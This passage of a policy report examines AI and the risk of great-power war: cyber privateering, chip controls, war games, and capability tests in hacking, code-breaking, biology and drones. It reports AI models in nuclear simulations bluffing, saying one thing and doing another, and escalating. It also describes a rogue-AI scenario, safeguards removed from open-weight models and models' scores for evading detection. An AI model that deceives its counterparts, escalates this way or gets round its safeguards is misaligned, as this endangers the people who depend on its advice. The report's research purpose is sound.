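Lee's bill stalled, but in August President Trump set up a more limited programme in a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). Vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups if federal officials approve each operation in writing beforehand. The two officials in charge may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. The government may require a company to post a bond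 of at least $1 million.

*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) argues that the US programme to involve companies in offensive cyber operations is contracting rather than privateering, and that companies have no obvious financial reason to take part. The programme also relies on an exception for law enforcement in American computer-crime law, and no court has yet decided whether that exception covers a private company. In October the government was preparing to appoint leaders for the programme but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

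Companies in Trump's programme may not target groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. But officials must assume that a group is outside this ban unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This may be the most dangerous part of the programme, because evidence linking hackers to a government is often thin. A company could destroy a server that it thought belonged to a criminal gang but that a Russian intelligence service was using. Washington would have approved the attack in writing, so the supervision that restrains the companies also makes it harder for the United States to deny responsibility.

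Egloff had already warned that American cyber privateering could cause needless escalation, provoke reprisals and set a bad precedent, according to the University of Oxford's *Florian Egloff Writes About the Risks of Making Policy*. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* argues, however, that the government could set up systems to limit accidental damage. Trump's memorandum contains such rules, including an order to stop at once if an operation hits an American computer by mistake. These rules would not stop China or Russia from licensing their own companies on looser terms.

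### Oil in 1941 and chips today

The United States began restricting exports to Japan in 1938, the year after Japan invaded China. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Vietnam, and the United States froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil. As Ford recounts in *Is history repeating itself?*, Britain and the Netherlands followed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

The investor Ray Dalio compared American limits on AI chips to the oil embargo on Japan, saying that "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* argues that export controls gave Japan a reason to attack before it lost the means to fight, and that controls on chips, though necessary, could give China the same reason.

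This argument applies only when a state faces a deadline, as Japan did. Imports supplied about nine-tenths of its oil. The sanctions cut off 88 percent of those imports, according to The Western Journal's *Biden Admin Charts Path of No Return with China*, which takes the figure from the History website. On those figures, Japan kept about a fifth of its usual supply. On 31 July 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that stocks would last two years, or 18 months if there was a war. The longer Japan's leaders waited, the less fuel the fleet would have, and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies were within reach.

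Unlike a ship's fuel, a chip lasts for years, so a country under embargo can keep using the computers it already has. The controls of October 2022 were sweeping, but Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe their purpose as restricting access to leading-edge chips. Many weapons use older types, which China makes itself. China depends on foreign suppliers mainly for the most advanced chips and the machines to make them, and losing those would not stop its armed forces from operating.

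It could still leave China further behind. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 500. If China can only replace chips as they wear out, while the United States doubles its stock every year, China's compute falls from a fifth of the American total to a fortieth in three years, even though all its data centres are still running. China could tolerate this if AI remained an ordinary commercial technology. But if its leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would face a deadline much like Japan's, except that it would come from the sudden shift in power that Fearon described, and nobody could calculate the date from a stockpile.

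Japan could also hope to seize what it lacked. China could not easily do the same with chips, because Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise and would probably stop working in an invasion. But chip controls weaken one of China's reasons for leaving Taiwan alone, since the less it can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if a war shuts the factories, while American companies would lose their main supplier.

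The embargo did not make war inevitable, since Japan's leaders could have sought a settlement by withdrawing from China and Indochina, but misunderstanding made a settlement harder. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, which features the historian Michael Barnhart, describes how the two governments fundamentally misread each other and how American agencies fought over how to apply the sanctions. Japan's main aim was self-reliance, and each new restriction made that aim seem more urgent. Chip controls have similarly made self-reliance seem more urgent to China.

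A less dramatic precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Soviet Union never went to war over these restrictions, and it still obtained key technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the present controls on China are similarly porous and warns that such systems expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect.

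CoCom is probably a better guide than Japan in 1941 to how China will respond, because China, like the Soviet Union, has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry. But CoCom was also easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate because it leaked. If the United States stopped the leaks in its chip controls, China's position would become more like Japan's.

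## War games played by people and by AI models

History has few cases that resemble a race for AI, so some researchers study it through war games, in which players act as rival governments or companies in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Armed forces have long used such games to train officers and to explore how a war might go. Games about AI range from two-hour discussions among officials to simulations in which AI models play both sides.

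### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams race to develop AI, and the race can turn into a war over it. The game grew out of role-playing sessions that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn covers two years. A team can take two actions it invents, such as bribing a rival's engineers or blockading Taiwan, and also decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep those choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by comparing the teams' scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power and rolling dice. The race ends with a technology much like AGI, and a final dice roll usually determines whether it is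 safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The results are what three facilitators remembered, so the evidence is weaker than readers might expect from 43 games. The same three people also helped design the game and write the paper. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each of them the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed the patterns they had noticed, and the three sorted the lists into groups together. The paper therefore describes most of its findings with words like "often" rather than with numbers.

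| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Someone stole model weights or research secrets | One of the most common events in all games |
| Companies sided with their own governments | Typical |
| The side in second place attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories | Around a third of the most recent games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final AI jointly | Few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
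| A team used nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
| A team delayed its final AI because of safety concerns | No games |

The national blocs formed without much prompting. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The American company teams usually wanted something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation, and hid more from their government than the Chinese companies did.

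Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. The better hackers could then steal the research, and suddenly both blocs could build the final AI. In other games, the bloc that was about to lose launched a cyberattack or a military attack on the leader, much as the theory of preventive attack predicts.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. This complicates the case for MAIM, whose supporters want states to improve their cyberweapons.

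Some of the results come partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. Military and cyber power count towards victory, so teams have a reason to collect them. The breakdown of agreements is also weaker evidence about real governments than it seems. Players gain most by cheating in the last round, when nobody can retaliate afterwards, and unlike governments, they know roughly when the game will end.

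The teams' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss. Facilitators offered the option in almost every game, but no team took it. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people work on AI risk. Players may have wanted to see how the story ended, knowing that a bad outcome in the game would harm no one.

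After running the games, the three facilitators were much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They were also more willing to accept China coming first, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their change of mind is weak evidence, since there were only three of them and they had designed the game themselves. But such a guarantee is what a state considering a preventive attack would most want, and it deserves more study than it has had.

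### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are shorter, and all the players are on the same side. In each, 10 to 16 people play the US president's senior national security advisers for two hours and recommend a response to an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND's Rich Girven says the series provides structured feedback on policy questions that are still largely speculative.

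Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

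- If China was to blame, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, designed to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks.

A government can't easily ask China for help while mobilising against it, so the players would have had to choose between the two. They could have waited for proof, but they said fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. In RAND's scenario, the players learn who was responsible after a week, whereas the United States took more than two years to charge anyone with the 2018 Olympics attack. In a real case, American leaders might start a confrontation with the country whose cooperation they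 most needed.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which machines were most at risk. This is the most useful result of the exercise because an ordinary cyberattack on robots and power stations would expose the same weaknesses, however likely or unlikely a rogue AI is.

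Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND Europe later found higher-ranking players for exercises on AI and hacking. As Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

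Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, is about the race to AGI. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support. In the six runs described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

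This fits Karl Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI is. The players all had the same briefing but still disagreed about what to do. However, the players' beliefs may not have caused their advice, since someone who already wants to confront China has a reason to believe that reaching AGI first is decisive.

### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

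On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a game in which a group from two House committees played the United States and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. The agent's training covered Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Participants included the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

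In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise in the summer of 2027, and its hackers prepare to disrupt the transport that American forces would need. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and the other five involved newer weaknesses, such as software that plans deliveries and AI systems that attackers could trick with malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

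| Move | The members of Congress | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defences over traditional and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that serve shippers |
| 3 | Went on defending a broad range of targets | Attacked undefended logistics software to corrupt the data behind decisions |

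The exercise drew attention to American forces' reliance on commercial shipping firms and their software. An attacker who can't get into a military network may find it easier to delay the contractors.

Red Kraken's success is less impressive, because the rules favour an attacker that can see where the defender has put its tokens. If each side had 30 tokens (an invented number) and the defender put three on each of ten targets, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five, while the defender's tokens on the other five would be wasted. Real hackers also have this advantage, since they choose where to strike, but its size in the game depends on the three-token rule and the number of targets.

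CSIS concluded that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively, but one game can't establish that, because nobody compared the agent's moves with those of Chinese planners. An agent trained on past Chinese operations will also tend to repeat them. The date of the crisis in the game is another assumption, and American spy agencies had judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. CSIS, which designs such games, recommended that Congress fund more of them.

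The players also had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Their decision would be better evidence about the danger of war than the token game is, but reporters had to leave before play began, and CSIS published only the players' choices about defending networks.

### AI models as national leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let AI models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues.

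The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). The models and the experts each advised an American president during a simulated standoff between an aircraft carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' advice could be more aggressive than the experts', and it shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The models in both studies are long out of date.

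In a third experiment, which made headlines in 2026, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Their makers have since replaced all three with more capable models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

A turn worked as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
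2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what to do. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff.
4. Both sides' actions took effect at once.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions on a scale from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The list described each action but did not show its position on the scale. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a disobedient commander, and disclosed this only to that model.

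The models matched their words to their actions about 70 percent of the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. All 21 games involved nuclear threats or alerts of some kind. Payne's percentages work out as follows, with each model appearing 14 times because it played both sides of the game against itself:

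| Model | Reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached or passed the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against forces on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland. On Payne's scale, a threat of strategic attack ranks above the actual use of tactical weapons, so the first column may include some games in which a model only made threats. In the last column, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents that worsened an already extreme choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

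GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. In one game it held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed to the difference.

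No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Human leaders do make concessions under such pressure. Kennedy, for example, helped to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

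### Why the models escalated

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer writers have explained how to accept defeat or end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would pick up the threats and miss the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

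The game's objectives are another possible cause. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is the nearest thing to a replication of Payne's study. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red was then given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

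League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and no fixed list of actions, and either difference could matter. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing those two features separately. That would be cheap, and until someone does it, nobody can say whether Payne measured a tendency of the models or an effect of the game.

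Payne's rules support the suspicion about objectives. Every game had a winner and a loser, and most ended in a knockout. Conceding in such a game brings a player closer to losing, while a real leader can give up a claim to some territory and remain in office for years.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models with single questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

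Panda and Reddie report that 95 percent of Payne's games involved tactical nuclear use, but that figure counts whole games, while the one above counts decisions. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of such games would include it at least once. Much of the gap could therefore come from the difference in what is counted. The rest might come from opponents provoking each other or from other differences between the two tests.

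### What a war game can show

How often something happens in a war game depends on the game's design, so the figure is not a forecast of real events. If Payne had given more of the scenarios deadlines, GPT-5.2 would probably have used nuclear weapons more often, without any change in real-world danger. But people who hear that something happened in 95 percent of games naturally take it for a forecast. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that planners who see a pre-emptive strike come out best in six simulations out of ten will carry that number into their assessments of real threats.

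More runs don't solve this problem. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise but wrong answer. The same problem affects the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, whose three facilitators shared lessons between games.

Changes that should not matter can also alter what a model does. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Payne's six games between each pair of models used different scenarios, and replaying the same game might have given a different result. Jensen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

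A model's choices also depend on which country it advises. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often on behalf of North Korea. This may reflect a stereotype or a fair guess about a weak state with few other ways to defend itself, and the test can't show which. A model may also repeat events from its training data. When League and Dawson ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board.

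Human players also have weaknesses. They risk nothing, and League and Dawson point out that games push people to act when real leaders might not. Waiting for better intelligence makes for a poor game, but it may be how most crises end. Panda and Reddie emphasise one advantage of human games, which is that players can explain their decisions afterwards. Their reasons can be useful even if the outcome was a fluke. Robot Insurgency is valuable because its players explained how their advice depended on who had attacked.

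Games are better at revealing possibilities that planners have overlooked. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI simulations could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and which policies leave more room for error. One surprising game is enough for this, because planners can check the result against other evidence. After the CSIS exercise, for instance, officials could find out which shipping firms the armed forces depend on and how well those firms protect their software, without knowing how likely a war over Taiwan is.

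Payne's results would matter most if governments let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do so. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. A model could still influence the decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the options a president sees. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested how a human leader would respond to such advice.

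Armed forces may delegate decisions in cyber defence much sooner. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. It was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). General Eubank said afterwards that the biggest lesson for the Army's cyber command was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from such agents. Breaking Defense took this to mean that the military might have to let the agents act on their own if an attack was fast enough.

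This is a predictable conclusion for an exercise that was meant to promote AI agents and included companies that sell them. It may also be correct, since people can't respond to an attack that is over in seconds. But an agent with permission to act alone might follow an intruder back into a foreign government's network and damage it, which could start a conflict even if no AI is involved with nuclear weapons.

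## Tests of dual-use abilities in hacking, code-breaking, biology and drones

In the CSIS war game, an AI agent disrupted American ports by placing tokens on them. Researchers test what AI could do to a real network by giving a model a task whose result they can check, such as getting into a locked part of a system, and counting how often it succeeds.

The more realistic a test is, the more its score reveals about real attacks. Most test networks have nobody defending them, which makes models look more capable than they would be against a defended network. Testers also tend to switch off the public version's safeguards to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. A model's performance on its own is a poor guide to what an untrained person could do with its help, which has to be measured in a trial with a control group.

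### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, for models to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The seven models tested got further when they were given more computing power per attempt, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore only reflect how much computing power the testers allowed.

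Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the company network, in April 2026. The AI Security Institute had deliberately left a weak route into that network. It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

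| Test network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company, planted route) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

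Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well under half of what GPT-6 Astra needed. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the result: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78 percent, and all the runs were against the same network.

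The price of an attempt may matter more to a criminal than the success rate. If only one attempt in 100 on real companies worked, and failures cost as much as successes, each successful break-in would cost about $17,000, which a gang could recover from one modest ransom.

Results are less dramatic in tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several "zero-days", flaws that nobody had reported before, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty category. It solved 39 percent of those rated hard but only 30 percent of those rated medium, so the ratings were a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

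OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI (2026) explained that the model can find previously unknown security flaws when given the right tools and access. One criterion for that level is carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The AI Security Institute thinks its results support the rating, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

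Irregular also tested evasion, which includes avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely above its predecessor's 51 percent. This matters for MAIM because its supporters want sabotage to be quiet. A state could use such a model to get into a rival's data centre and still be caught, which would start the open confrontation it was trying to avoid.

Hacking tests quickly go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench, but only 39 percent when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the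 faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### When other groups get the same ability

OpenAI can refuse to help a customer break into a hospital and can close the customer's account. It limits the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals to approved security specialists. No one can control an open-weight model this way, because users can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

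Criminals and smaller states therefore have to wait roughly as long as it takes an open-weight model to match a newly released closed one. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to seven months for hacking. The AI Security Institute's estimate, published in the summer, was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, The Decoder reported. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, in May or June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

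The AI Security Institute's figure may not hold, as the institute warned that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some groups won't have to wait for open-weight models, because they can steal a closed model's weights or trick the public version into helping. Other groups will have the model but still lack people who can launder a ransom.

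In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read it as a sign that the alliance had given up on keeping the ability in safe hands.

Wider access also makes attacks harder to attribute. Investigators have long treated a very skilled attack as a sign of a major state, since few others could manage one. Skill stops being useful evidence once a ransom gang can download an AI model that supplies it. A gang that shuts down a power grid during a crisis over Taiwan could bring American retaliation against China, and a smaller state that wanted a war between the two could try to provoke one this way.

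### Code-breaking

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), people mostly managed the project and checked calculations rather than supplying expertise.

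The attack halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting a 128-bit strength to 64 bits, for example, would reduce the work from about 10³⁸ steps to about 10¹⁹, which a rich government might manage.

No system in use depended on HAWK, and reviewers expect to find weaknesses in candidates. Researchers had completely broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. Mythos Preview also made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) called both results substantial research advances. The results showed that AI could do expert code-breaking, but gave little reason to think that it would break established codes.

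More serious news came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They told the US government, which helped decide what to disclose. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in use. Whitehouse also said that the NCSC had learned of it through classified channels.

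It is hard for outsiders to judge how dangerous the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes both statements. The two may be compatible if an attack is too expensive to use on ordinary people but worth the cost against an embassy.

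A secret ability to read messages would give one side an advantage that the other cannot see. During the talks that led to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, American code-breakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation. They learned that Japan would accept six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, though it was asking for seven. The United States held out for six and got it. The code-breaker Herbert Yardley revealed this in a 1931 book, which caused outrage in Japan.

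A country that suspects something similar today has more to fear than a poor bargain. If an enemy might be able to read or forge military orders, leaders could doubt that a genuine order would reach their nuclear forces, and might let commanders fire without one. Asking the United States wouldn't settle the doubt, because it would deny having the ability either way. Replacing the codes doesn't protect messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored.

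Code-breaking can also calm a crisis, because a government that reads its rival's messages and finds no plan to attack has less reason to strike first. The rival gets no such reassurance. In December 2026 the rival was China, which knew that the weaknesses existed but had no public information about where they were. Code-breaking matters mainly to major powers, and it raises the risk of a war over AI, started by a state that believes it is losing its secrets and its deterrent.

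### Biology

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, but a good protocol is of limited use to someone who has never handled cells. The best evidence about novices comes from randomised trials, whose results conflict.

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave them tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, or four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the task results, Active Site estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by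 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6.

A study by Scale AI and SecureBio, published in early 2026, found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of four tests. But the participants worked at computers and did no laboratory work.

People who worry less about biological weapons think the difference between the two results shows that the real obstacle is manual skill, which AI can't pass on in text. Those who worry more reply that four successes against five is far too few to rule out a doubling, and that the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Both are right about the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether better models can coach people through mistakes at the bench. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be the obvious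 way to find out.

Trials with novices may also miss the people who would gain most from AI, and a trained biologist who wanted to cause harm would be more dangerous than a beginner. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither increase was statistically significant.

Most states would have little use for a contagious weapon that could spread to their own people. A small group or a single person with no population to protect is more likely to use one. Such an attack could still cause a war between states, because it can be hard to tell whether an outbreak is deliberate or natural. Governments were still arguing about the origin of Covid-19 years after it appeared.

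### Drones

The evidence on drones comes from combat. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, so jamming the radio link often makes it miss. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target, and a small onboard computer keeps the drone on course after the link fails.

In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that AI guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drone attacks that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without AI and about 1.3 with it. The estimate comes from field use, where drones weren't randomly assigned to pilots, so better crews or easier targets could explain part of the gain. AI-guided drones were also rare at the time, making up around 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024.

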